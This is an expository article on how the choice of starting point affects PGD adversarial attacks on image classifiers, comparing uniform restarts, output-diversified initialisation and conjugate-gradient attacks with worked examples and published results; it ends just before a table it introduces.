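# How the starting point affects PGD attacks, and the case for testing defences with ACG and PGD-ODI

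## What does a PGD attack measure, and where does its starting point come in?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small fixed limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. For images, the limit is usually so tight that a person would hardly notice the change, yet an ordinary network that labels the original "cat" may label the altered copy "lorry". Researchers have proposed many defences, and they usually score one by attacking it. They search near each test image for an adversarial example, then count the images that the classifier still gets right.

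The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues put it forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It is still widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack. PGD starts near the original image and moves in small steps towards a mistake, so what it finds can depend on where it starts.

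Two proposals address that weakness. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, introduced output-diversified initialisation (ODI), which chooses starting points by their effect on the classifier's scores. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which keeps the usual starting points but changes the direction of the steps.

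### What the attacker may do

A robustness score means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Here the attacker wants any wrong answer from the model.

The limit on changes takes the form of an epsilon-ball, the set of all inputs within distance epsilon of the original. The running case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. Classifiers usually receive these numbers divided by 255, and for that reason the customary limit appears as 8/255. It means that no colour value may move by more than 8 levels. A value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values may move at once. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public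 leaderboard of defended classifiers, fixed this limit for CIFAR-10. In symbols, with $x$ for the original image,

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The distance in this formula is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single value. The "ball" it produces is shaped like a cube. Attacks also keep every value within the valid range for an image.

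This threat model is narrow because it does not allow the attacker to rotate the photograph or put a sticker on the object. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that it does not match real threats perfectly. They defend it because it is precise, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

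The last part of the threat model is the attacker's knowledge. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network and all its weights, so it can compute gradients through the network. Carlini and colleagues justify this setting with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold up even when the adversary knows how it works. Gradients also make the search feasible, because there are too many images to check one by one. Even if only whole levels are allowed, each colour value has up to 17 permitted settings, so the ball around one CIFAR-10 picture can hold about $10^{3780}$ images.

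### Two ways to measure closeness to a mistake

The attacker needs a number that rises as the classifier approaches an error. Both of the common choices start from the logits, the classifier's raw scores, one per class, of which the highest decides the prediction. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $y$ for the true class. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers also use in training, is

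$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The margin loss is simpler:

$$\mathrm{margin} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

It subtracts the true-class logit from the highest wrong-class logit, and above zero the attack has succeeded.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship. The margin loss is −2 and the cross-entropy is about 0.13. After a few attack steps, the logits are 3, 3.2 and −1. The margin loss is now 0.2 and the prediction is "dog". Cross-entropy has also risen, to about 0.81, but there is no fixed cross-entropy value at which the prediction becomes wrong. With ten classes, for example, a prediction that gives the true class a probability of 0.3 can be right or wrong, depending on how the other 0.7 is divided among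 the remaining nine.

The margin loss is also called the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they compared seven objectives for an attack aimed at a chosen class, and a logit difference of this kind worked best.

The choice of loss affects the score. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and ordinary computer arithmetic may round it to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a defended CIFAR-10 model on which this happened for almost every colour value. PGD failed against it until they divided the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction. This is a case of gradient masking, where gradients carry no useful information although adversarial examples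 exist. The margin loss avoids this problem, though extreme scaling of the logits could in principle defeat it too. Across 43 defended models, Croce and Hein's most consistently effective version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss.

### The PGD update

PGD repeats one line of arithmetic. With $x_k$ for the image after $k$ steps, $f$ for the classifier's logits, $L$ for the chosen loss and $\eta$ for the step size,

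$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_k} L(f(x_k), y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ contains one number for each colour value, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that value increases slightly. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

The sign function keeps only whether each of those numbers is positive or negative, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step, up or down. This suits the L-infinity limit, because changing one value doesn't reduce how far another can change. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other move of the same size would raise it more.

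The projection Proj puts the result back into the ball. For an L-infinity ball this is just clipping: a colour value that began at 100 and now stands at 107 would go to 109 after a step of 2, and the projection returns it to 108. (The method climbs, in spite of its name, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels within a limit of 8. They took 7 steps to generate adversarial examples for training and 20 in their hardest test.

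PGD builds on older attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size epsilon from the original image. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) extended it to the basic iterative method, which takes repeated small steps with clipping. Carlini and colleagues regard that method as nearly identical to PGD, apart from the random start.

### Starting points and restarts

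The update turns $x_k$ into $x_{k+1}$, so PGD needs a starting point $x_0$. Once $x_0$ is chosen, the rest of the attack is deterministic unless the classifier itself is random. Neural networks produce losses with many peaks, and PGD tends to climb whichever one it starts below. It can finish on a peak where the margin loss is still negative, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the ball. If the loss had only one peak inside the ball, a poor start would only slow the attack down.

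PGD usually starts from either the original image or a uniform start, which is a point drawn uniformly at random from the epsilon-ball. In a uniform start, each colour value gets its own random offset between −epsilon and +epsilon. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a study of the paths PGD takes, uses uniform starts. Yamamura and colleagues begin the first run at the centre of the permitted region and later runs from uniform starts. The centre matches the original image except where a colour value is close to 0 or 255. If epsilon is 8, a value of 2 may range from 0 to 10, so its centre is 5.

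A random offset gives the attack a chance when the gradient at the original image is useless. Carlini and colleagues advise trying one at least once, and they report that earlier work had found ten or more random starting points effective. Each complete run from a new starting point is a restart. The rule for combining restarts works image by image: an input counts as broken if any run breaks it. Let $c_{n,r}$ be 1 if the classifier is still right about image $n$ after run $r$, and 0 if it is wrong. For $N$ images and $R$ runs,

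$$\text{accuracy after attack} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\prod_{r=1}^{R} c_{n,r}.$$

A single zero makes the product zero, so adding another run can only lower the result or leave it unchanged.

Reporting the best single run is a weaker test than counting an image as broken if any run breaks it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two images and two attacks, each of which breaks a different image. Each attack alone produces a 50% error rate, while trying both on each image and keeping whatever works produces 100%. Goodfellow calls this combination attack bundling and counts restarts as one form of it.

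Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show the effect. Their defended network kept 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps and 90.4% against 20 such runs. With 100 steps per run, the figures were 91.8% and 89.3%. Averaging over runs hides the gain from repeating the attack. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) first reported success rates averaged over several runs, then repeated the attacks with three random starts per input. Success rates rose on all four datasets, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

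Attack budgets also need careful reading. Durgule's robustness test uses 20 steps and three restarts, and keeps the worst case for each image. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses "PGD-10×5" to mean 10 steps and five restarts for each of two step sizes, so the label covers ten runs plus a one-step perturbation.

### Why the score is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy usually means the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls this adversarial accuracy and describes it as the main metric of robustness benchmarks. Ideally, researchers would measure the true worst-case figure, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right at every point of the epsilon-ball. Computing that exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko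 and colleagues note, so there is no practical general method for large networks.

An attack gives evidence in one direction only. If it finds an adversarial example, the classifier fails on that input and the matter is closed. If it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have been poor. The measured figure can therefore sit above the true one but never below it. (Certified methods approach from the other side: they prove that some inputs are safe and so give a lower bound, often a very loose one.)

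Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network shows how far the measured figure can move while the classifier stays the same.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Testing this network with FGSM alone would overstate its robustness by at least ten points. Even 45.8% is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

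A weak attack can therefore make a defence look more robust than it is. A high score can come from a good classifier or a bad search, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. This has been common in practice. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of four attacks, on more than 50 published models, the robust accuracy of 13 of them fell by more than 10% from the published figure.

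Attacks are easy to compare for the same reason. If two attacks use the same deterministic classifier, epsilon and images, the one that leaves the lower accuracy gives the closer estimate of the classifier's true robust accuracy.

### Success rate and robust accuracy

Tashiro and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy after an attack, where lower is better for the attacker, while Yamamura and colleagues report the attack success rate, where higher is better. The two add up to 100% only if images the classifier gets wrong before any attack count as successes.

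The condition is reasonable because the original image is itself in the epsilon-ball, so a classifier that gets it wrong has failed within the limit. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly before an adversarial example counts.

Take 10,000 test images, of which a classifier gets 8,700 right, and an attack that breaks 4,200 of those. That leaves 4,500 correct, a robust accuracy of 45%. If the 1,300 clean errors count, the success rate is 55%. If they do not, it is 4,200 out of 8,700, or 48.3%, and the conversion becomes

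$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Anyone who took the 48.3% and simply subtracted it from 100% would credit the defence with 51.7%, almost seven points too many.

Yamamura and colleagues used the full 10,000-image test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their success rates include images the model misclassifies even without an attack. Robust accuracy is therefore 100% minus the success rate. ACG's success rate of 80.63% against one CIFAR-100 model corresponds to a robust accuracy of 19.37%.

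## How much does the starting point change what PGD finds?

Two results about starting points seem to contradict each other. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD very many times, saw almost the same final loss each time, and inferred that PGD is close to the best attack that uses only gradients. In 2020, Tashiro and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network from the same laboratory. By starting from ODI points, they found adversarial examples that 20 uniform restarts had missed.

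Both results can hold because uniform starts differ a great deal as images but produce nearly the same logits. PGD therefore tends to move from all of them towards the same wrong class, and a hundred such restarts may explore little more than one.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 uniformly random points per image and continuing each run until the cross-entropy stopped rising. The final losses for each image formed a narrow cluster without outliers, both on ordinary networks and on adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial examples generated during training.

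Two end points were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped partway along the straight line between them, so PGD had found many separate local maxima with similar loss.

From this the researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better peaks than PGD does. They conceded that isolated, much higher peaks could exist, but argued that these must be hard to find with gradient methods because so many restarts had found none.

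I think that last step is too strong. If a share $p$ of uniformly random starts leads to a better peak, the chance that $R$ restarts all miss it is $(1-p)^R$. A hundred thousand misses are good evidence (at the 95% level) that $p$ is below about 0.003%. But $p$ is a share of *uniform* starts, and a gradient attack can choose its starting points in the ball in other ways.

### How far a uniform start moves a logit

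Suppose a logit is linear near the original image, with gradient $g$, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logit by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. Suppose also that all $d$ entries of the gradient have the same size $a$, though their signs may differ. The attacker changes the logit most by shifting every colour value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the helpful direction, which moves the logit by $a\varepsilon d$.

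In a uniform start, each $\delta_i$ has mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2/3$. The values are independent, so their variances add up, and the change in the logit has standard deviation $a\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. As a fraction of the largest possible move, that is

$$\frac{a\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}}{a\varepsilon d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3d}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $d = 3072$, so the standard deviation of the logit change from a uniform random start is 1/96, or about 1%, of the maximum change. It is this small because random pixel shifts mostly cancel, whereas the attacker's shifts all move the logit in the same direction. A single PGD step of 2 levels from the original image, within a limit of 8, moves the logit by a quarter of the maximum, which is 24 times that standard deviation.

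The fraction is about 2% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 0.15% for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. The same calculation applies to a margin, since the difference between two linear logits is also linear.

Real gradients have entries of unequal size, and then the fraction becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

This percentage is smallest when the entries are equal, so 1% is the minimum. It rises to about 1.3% if the entries follow a bell curve around zero, and to 3.3% if only 300 of the 3,072 colour values matter, all equally. In the extreme case, where a logit depends on a single colour value, it is 58%, and uniform starts would explore that logit quite well.

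Tashiro and colleagues drew ten uniform starts for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and fed them to an adversarially trained network. The logit vectors for the same image were 0.38 apart on average, compared with 6.41 for ODI starts. After two steps of PGD, the runs from uniform starts were still only 0.43 apart. The uniform starts were far apart as images, though. With a limit of 8 levels, two of them differ by more than 5 levels per colour value on average.

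### Two routes from one image

A small gap between starting points can matter because PGD can take paths that lead to different results. In the following example, one of two paths fails.

Fix a pattern of ups and downs, one for each colour value, and let $t$ measure how far an image has moved along it. At $t = 1$ every value has shifted by the full epsilon along the pattern, at $t = -1$ by the full epsilon against it, and $t = 0$ is the original. A uniform start then has a $t$ that varies around zero with standard deviation 1/96, or 0.0104. Suppose that the margins of two wrong classes are

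$$\text{B}: -1 + 0.8t, \qquad \text{C}: -1.2 - 1.5t.$$

The margin loss is the higher of these margins. At $t = 0$ that is B's, so PGD increases $t$ to raise it. PGD stops at $t = 1$, where B's margin is −0.2 and the image is still correctly classified. But an adversarial example exists at $t = -1$, where class C has a margin of +0.3.

The two lines cross at $t = -0.087$. PGD climbs towards B from any start above that value and towards C from any start below it. The crossing is over eight standard deviations from the centre, so a uniform start has about a 3 in $10^{17}$ chance of landing on C's side. 100,000 such restarts would all reach the same final loss and miss the adversarial example.

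The benefit of restarts depends on how close the two classes are at the original image. In the table, both slopes stay the same and only C's initial margin changes.

| C's margin at the original | Routes divide at | Distance in standard deviations | Uniform starts that lead to C | Chance that 20 restarts include one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.20 | t = −0.087 | 8.3 | about 3 in 10¹⁷ | practically zero |
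| −1.05 | t = −0.022 | 2.1 | 1.8% | 31% |
| −1.01 | t = −0.004 | 0.4 | 34% | over 99.9% |

Uniform restarts work well when two wrong classes are nearly tied, and hardly at all when one has a clear lead.

In the example, the gradients for B and C point in exactly opposite directions, which keeps the arithmetic to one variable. The failure would still occur if the signs of the two gradients were unrelated. Climbing towards B would then leave C's margin near −1.2, and a uniform start would have to be about 11 standard deviations from the mean for PGD to climb towards C instead.

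The loss also affects the result. With three classes, PGD with cross-entropy avoids this particular failure, because the gradient combines both wrong classes and C's steeper slope outweighs B's higher margin. But if C's margin is changed to $-2.5 - 2.6t$, PGD with cross-entropy also ends at $t = 1$, although C's margin would reach +0.1 at $t = -1$.

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) make this argument more generally in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. The first gradient direction can send the search towards a class whose boundary lies outside the ball, even when another class's boundary lies inside it. They accept that random noise helps, but only when the attack is run several times.

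Their own attack starts from a random corner of the cube, shifting every colour value up or down by the full epsilon. Under the linear assumption, this raises the typical change in a logit to only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the maximum, or 1.8% on CIFAR-10.

Their results on ten defended CIFAR-10 models fit the argument. They tested Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's version of PGD with momentum and automatic step sizes, using a rescaled margin loss. Going from one run to five random restarts lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 0.42 points. Another attack also made five runs per image, but aimed each at a different one of the five most likely wrong classes, and accuracy was 0.72 to 2.99 points lower than with APGD's five restarts. The attacks used different losses, so the choice of target may not explain the whole gap. Still, aiming at five different classes seems to lower accuracy more than starting from five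 random points. This would be expected if APGD seldom changes the class it is moving towards, as Yamamura and colleagues later reported.

### What uniform restarts usually add

Tashiro and colleagues ran the most direct test, using 20-step PGD with the margin loss against six defences published in 2019. They compared a single run with 20 uniform restarts on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, at the customary limit of 8/255.

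| Defended model | Accuracy after one run | Accuracy after 20 uniform restarts | Points gained by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.63% | 61.93% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 61.17% | 60.77% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 59.69% | 56.49% | 3.20 |
| 4 | 50.57% | 49.91% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 47.19% | 46.39% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 47.70% | 47.07% | 0.63 |

On five of the six models, 19 extra runs broke between 40 and 80 more images out of 10,000. On Model 3, they broke 320 more, and ODI starts later broke far more. The extra runs did not change the ranking of the models.

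Starting at the original image instead of a random point makes even less difference. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on a defended CIFAR-10 network using seven steps of PGD. The network's accuracy was 43.2% with the random start and 43.27% with the original image, a difference of about seven images. For a variant of PGD that uses the raw gradient instead of its sign, accuracy was slightly higher with the random start, at 44.65% compared with 44.49%.

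This may be partly because PGD overwrites its starting offset. By the seventh step in Yang and colleagues' experiment, 86.9% of the colour values had reached the edge of their permitted range, regardless of the starting point.

Two starts can give the same accuracy while breaking different images. If the two sets of broken images differed greatly, pooling the runs would break many more images than either run alone. The small gains in the table suggest that such large differences are uncommon on most of these models. More recently, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) similarly called the improvement from random restarts marginal in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*.

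### Defences on which restarts matter

The 1% figure assumes that the logits are roughly linear, so that nearby starts share a gradient as well as a score. The logits cannot be roughly linear across the whole ball, because then all of Mądry and colleagues' runs on an image would have ended in the same corner of the cube instead of far apart.

Durgule's 2026 study gives some idea of how much the gradient can turn during PGD. It tracked 20-step PGD on small classifiers of clothing pictures, using 3,000 correctly classified images per model, and compared each gradient with the next by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for a model trained against perturbations of up to 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) and 0.198 for one trained against perturbations of up to 0.2.

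A linear approximation is clearly riskier for the second model, though a cross-entropy gradient can also change direction because the mix of wrong classes has changed. A gradient that changes direction is also not a sign of a fake defence. Under attacks of size 0.2, the model with the less stable gradient kept 68.24% accuracy, while the other kept 8.35%.

The study does not establish how much the starting point matters, because Durgule recorded one path per image from one random start and did not compare the restarts used to compute the accuracy figures.

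Logit pairing provides much stronger evidence that restarts can matter. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to pairs of examples. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, they reported that pairing each image with its adversarial counterpart raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also found that a version that pairs only clean images, and so needs less computation, was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

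Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested clean logit pairing and a related method, logit squeezing, which keeps the logits small. They first made PGD stronger without adding restarts, by using larger steps and 200 of them instead of 40. Then they kept those settings and raised the number of restarts from one to 10,000. These are the accuracies on 1,000 MNIST images:

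| Training method | Default PGD, one run | Stronger PGD, one run | Stronger PGD, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For the two logit methods, restarts alone lowered accuracy under attack by 25 and 34 points. This is a case of gradient masking. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a distorted surface with many local peaks, so a small change in the starting point could lead PGD to a different peak.

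Mosbach and colleagues also repeated, in effect, the restart experiment of Mądry and colleagues, using the network with clean logit pairing. They plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images. For some images, only a few starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee an error. Final losses therefore cluster narrowly only for some networks, and researchers cannot assume that they will for a new defence.

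Restarts also lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network in the table, by a smaller but still meaningful 4.7 points. Even when different starting points lead to similar final losses, a small difference can determine whether an image near the decision boundary is misclassified.

Restarts mattered less in the same researchers' CIFAR-10 tests, which used a limit of 16 levels. For logit squeezing, a longer attack with larger steps cut accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0% in a single run, and 100 restarts cut it to 1.7%. For the adversarially trained network, 100 restarts lowered accuracy only from 7.6% to 6.7%. On a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the stronger single run cut accuracy from 31.8% to 10.0%, and 100 restarts cut it to 3.6%. Most of the drop for logit squeezing and the Tiny ImageNet model came from the step settings,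 so comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the effect of the starting points.

### What "depends on initialisation" can mean

The effect of the starting point can mean the variation between one set of random starts and another, which is easy to measure and often tiny. When Tashiro and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's laboratory three times, with 20 uniform restarts each time, its accuracy was 46.06% with a spread of 0.02 percentage points.

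The effect of the starting point can also mean the change when the attacker chooses starts by a different rule. On the same network and with the same amount of computation, ODI starts left accuracy at 44.45%, a change about 80 times as large as the spread across random seeds. A small error bar across seeds is therefore little evidence of a thorough search. In the example with classes B and C, the final loss would be the same for every seed, and PGD would still miss the adversarial example.

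A better start lowers the upper bound that PGD gives on the classifier's robustness, but it doesn't change the true robustness. We can attribute the improvement to the start only if the comparison keeps the loss, the step sizes and the total number of gradient computations the same.

When almost no uniform start leads to a route, more uniform noise is a poor way to reach it. In the example, a start has to get below the dividing point of $t = -0.087$. A single step of 2 levels in the direction that favours class C takes the original image to $t = -0.25$.

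## How does output-diversified initialisation choose a starting point?

An attacker doesn't know in advance which wrong class is the best one to step towards, and the leading wrong class, which PGD follows, may be a bad guess. ODI instead picks a random direction in the space of logits, which has only ten dimensions on CIFAR-10, and then looks for pixel changes that move the logits in that direction.

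### The procedure

For each restart, Tashiro and colleagues do the following:

1. Draw a weight vector $w$ with one entry per class, each uniformly from −1 to 1.
2. Draw a point $x_0$ uniformly from the epsilon-ball.
3. Compute the gradient of the weighted sum of logits, $w^\top f(x)$, with respect to the input.
4. Move every colour value by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and project the result back into the ball.
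5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same $w$, then start PGD from the point reached.

By default there are two such moves, each of size epsilon. The direction comes from output-diversified sampling (ODS), the more general technique behind ODI, which also helps attacks that have no access to the target's gradients. The ODS direction is

$$v(x, f, w) = \frac{\nabla_x\,(w^\top f(x))}{\lVert \nabla_x\,(w^\top f(x)) \rVert_2},$$

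and the ODI update, with step size $\eta_{\mathrm{ODI}}$, is

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x_k + \eta_{\mathrm{ODI}}\,\mathrm{sign}(v(x_k, f, w))\big).$$

This is the PGD update with $w^\top f$ in place of the loss. Dividing by the gradient's length has no effect here because it doesn't change any signs. The division matters for attacks that limit Euclidean distance, where Tashiro and colleagues drop the sign function.

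In the earlier example with a picture of a cat and three classes, if the draw is −0.3 for cat, 0.9 for dog and −0.5 for ship, ODI mostly raises the dog logit and lowers the other two. If the next draw is 0.7, −0.2 and 0.8, ODI raises the cat and ship logits, and may begin by making the classifier more confident in the right answer.

That second draw is possible because ODI never uses the label. PGD's loss contains the true class $y$, whereas the true class has no special role in $w^\top f(x)$. Tashiro and colleagues compared ODI with starts taken from MultiTargeted, an earlier attack that aims each restart at a different wrong class. In ODI's terms, MultiTargeted sets the target's weight to 1, the true class's weight to −1 and the rest to 0. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's laboratory, PGD reduced accuracy to 44.33% from these label-based starts and to 44.45% from ODI's, a difference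 of about a dozen images in 10,000. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that the label helped because a MultiTargeted start is already an attack.

The default is two steps because of the width of the ball. Each colour value can range over $2\varepsilon$, from 8 levels below the original to 8 levels above it. Suppose the uniform draw puts a value at −6 and the gradient is positive. The first step of 8 levels takes the value to +2, and the second would take it to +10, which the projection cuts back to +8. Two steps can therefore move a value from anywhere in its range to either edge, if the gradient keeps the same sign.

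If the logits were exactly linear, every value would therefore end at an edge, and the result would vary only with $w$, not with the random point $x_0$. A single step from a uniform start would leave the colour values, on average, only three-quarters of the way from the original to the chosen edge.

PGD then needs enough steps to recover from a bad starting point. With steps of 2 levels, a colour value needs eight steps to cross from one edge of the allowed range to the other. Tashiro and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 attack leaves 18 PGD steps after the two ODI steps, which is enough to cross. They compare this attack with ordinary 20-step PGD, which takes about the same amount of computation because an ODI step takes about as much as a PGD step.

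### ODI on the example with two routes

In the earlier example, the margins of the wrong classes were $-1 + 0.8t$ for B and $-1.2 - 1.5t$ for C, and the only adversarial examples lay near $t = -1$. If the true-class logit stays at 0, these margins are also the logits. ODI then climbs

$$w_B(-1 + 0.8t) + w_C(-1.2 - 1.5t),$$

which has slope $0.8\,w_B - 1.5\,w_C$. ODI moves to the successful side whenever $0.8\,w_B$ is less than $1.5\,w_C$. Reversing the signs of both weights reverses this inequality, and both versions are equally likely, so the probability is 1/2. Uniform starts had practically no chance.

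In half of cases, ODI finds an adversarial example before PGD starts. Its first step takes $t$ to about −0.75, where C's margin is still negative, at about −0.08. Its second step takes $t$ to −1, where the margin is +0.3. In the other half, ODI goes to $t = 1$, where B leads and PGD gets stuck, as before. The probability that five restarts all fail is $1/2^5$, or about 3%. For twenty restarts, it is about one in a million.

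The chance is also one half if the signs of the two gradients are unrelated, again assuming that each gradient has entries of equal size. In about 37% of draws, ODI pushes C's logit up until the image is adversarial. In another 13%, the draw doesn't favour C but still helps, because ODI pushes B's logit down. That leaves C as the leading wrong class, and PGD then moves the image towards C.

The same coin toss can do harm. Change the margins to $-1 + 1.2t$ for B and $-1.2 - 0.9t$ for C. Now B is the correct target, and ordinary PGD reaches it from practically every uniform start. ODI still goes the wrong way half the time and leaves PGD stuck at $t = -1$, where C's margin is −0.3. Suppose 90 out of 100 images are like this and 10 are like the original example:

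| Attack | Images broken, on average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, one run or twenty | 90 |
| ODI, one run | 50 |
| ODI, five runs | 97 |

The gap on the first run is exaggerated, since many real images have adversarial examples along more than one route. But the first ODI restart is sometimes less effective than an ordinary one, as Tashiro and colleagues acknowledged when they plotted accuracy against the number of restarts. They gave the same reason, that a random direction is not always useful, and added that with more restarts at least one tends to be.

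This dependence on restarts has drawn criticism. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that ODS and its variants assume several restarts, and counts ACG's ability to vary the logits within a single run as an advantage. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency*, report experiments suggesting that restarts can diversify a search only to a limited extent. The researchers vary the search direction and the loss instead.

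### How far apart the starts are

On Tashiro and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 classifier, the logit vectors of ODI starts were about 17 times as far apart as those of uniform starts (6.41 compared with 0.38). The linear approximation predicts a ratio of about 24 if the ten logits have unrelated gradients. The sign of each pixel change then depends on all ten gradients, so ODI typically moves a logit by about $\sqrt{2/(10\pi)}$, or 25%, of its maximum, while a uniform start typically moves it by 1%. The measured ratio is lower, probably because real logits are not linear within the ball.

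After two PGD steps from uniform starts, the distance was only 0.43, so taking two gradient steps is not enough by itself to produce this variety. Longer PGD steps would probably not separate the runs, because under the linear approximation they would only bring the runs to the same corner sooner.

Tashiro and colleagues also drew 100 starts of each kind for a single test image and plotted histograms of the margin loss. The losses clustered around −1.0 for the uniform starts and for the points after two PGD steps, but covered a much wider range for the ODI starts. After attacks of 20 steps in total, the final losses still varied more for runs from ODI starts than for runs from uniform starts.

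This image is only one example, but it is relevant to the narrow clusters of final losses that Mądry and colleagues saw in 2017. At least on this image, a narrow cluster resulted partly from how the attacker chose the starting points. A wider spread includes worse results as well as better ones, but only the best run on each image counts.

### How many steps ODI needs

Tashiro and colleagues checked whether the default settings matter by attacking the same kind of robust CIFAR-10 model with 2, 4, 8 or 16 ODI steps and step sizes from epsilon down to an eighth of epsilon. They ran ten combinations five times each, with 20 restarts per run. Each combination's mean accuracy was between 44.42% and 44.47%. Single runs ranged from 44.36% to 44.52%, so the settings mattered less than the random draws.

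This supports using two steps, but every combination allowed a total movement of at least $2\varepsilon$, so the test doesn't show what happens if ODI is too short to cross the ball. Wang, Xu and Wang (2020) provide a little indirect evidence in *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training*, where they used ODI to start the attacks in training. When they redrew the starting noise for every batch, networks trained with two ODI-style steps kept 45.57% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.05% for one step. But this accuracy measures the quality of the trained network, and they also randomised the step size.

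A step of size epsilon is not always suitable either. For MNIST, epsilon is usually 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Tashiro and colleagues considered a step of that size too coarse for exploring such a large ball. Their tuned attack on MNIST uses 50 ODI steps of 0.05.

### Should the weights be uniform?

ODI draws $w$ without using information about the classifier. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, argue that this wastes restarts, because some directions suit a particular defence better than others. They attacked 11 defended models with 50 ODI restarts and collected the weight vectors from the runs that succeeded. If the choice of $w$ made no difference, the successful weights would average about zero for every class, but they were biased on all 11 models.

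*Supplementary Material for “Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack”* breaks the averages down for 12 defences on CIFAR-10, according to the wrong class in which the attack ended. It ranks the wrong classes by their logits on the original image. Here are five of the defences, under the short names that Liu and colleagues use:

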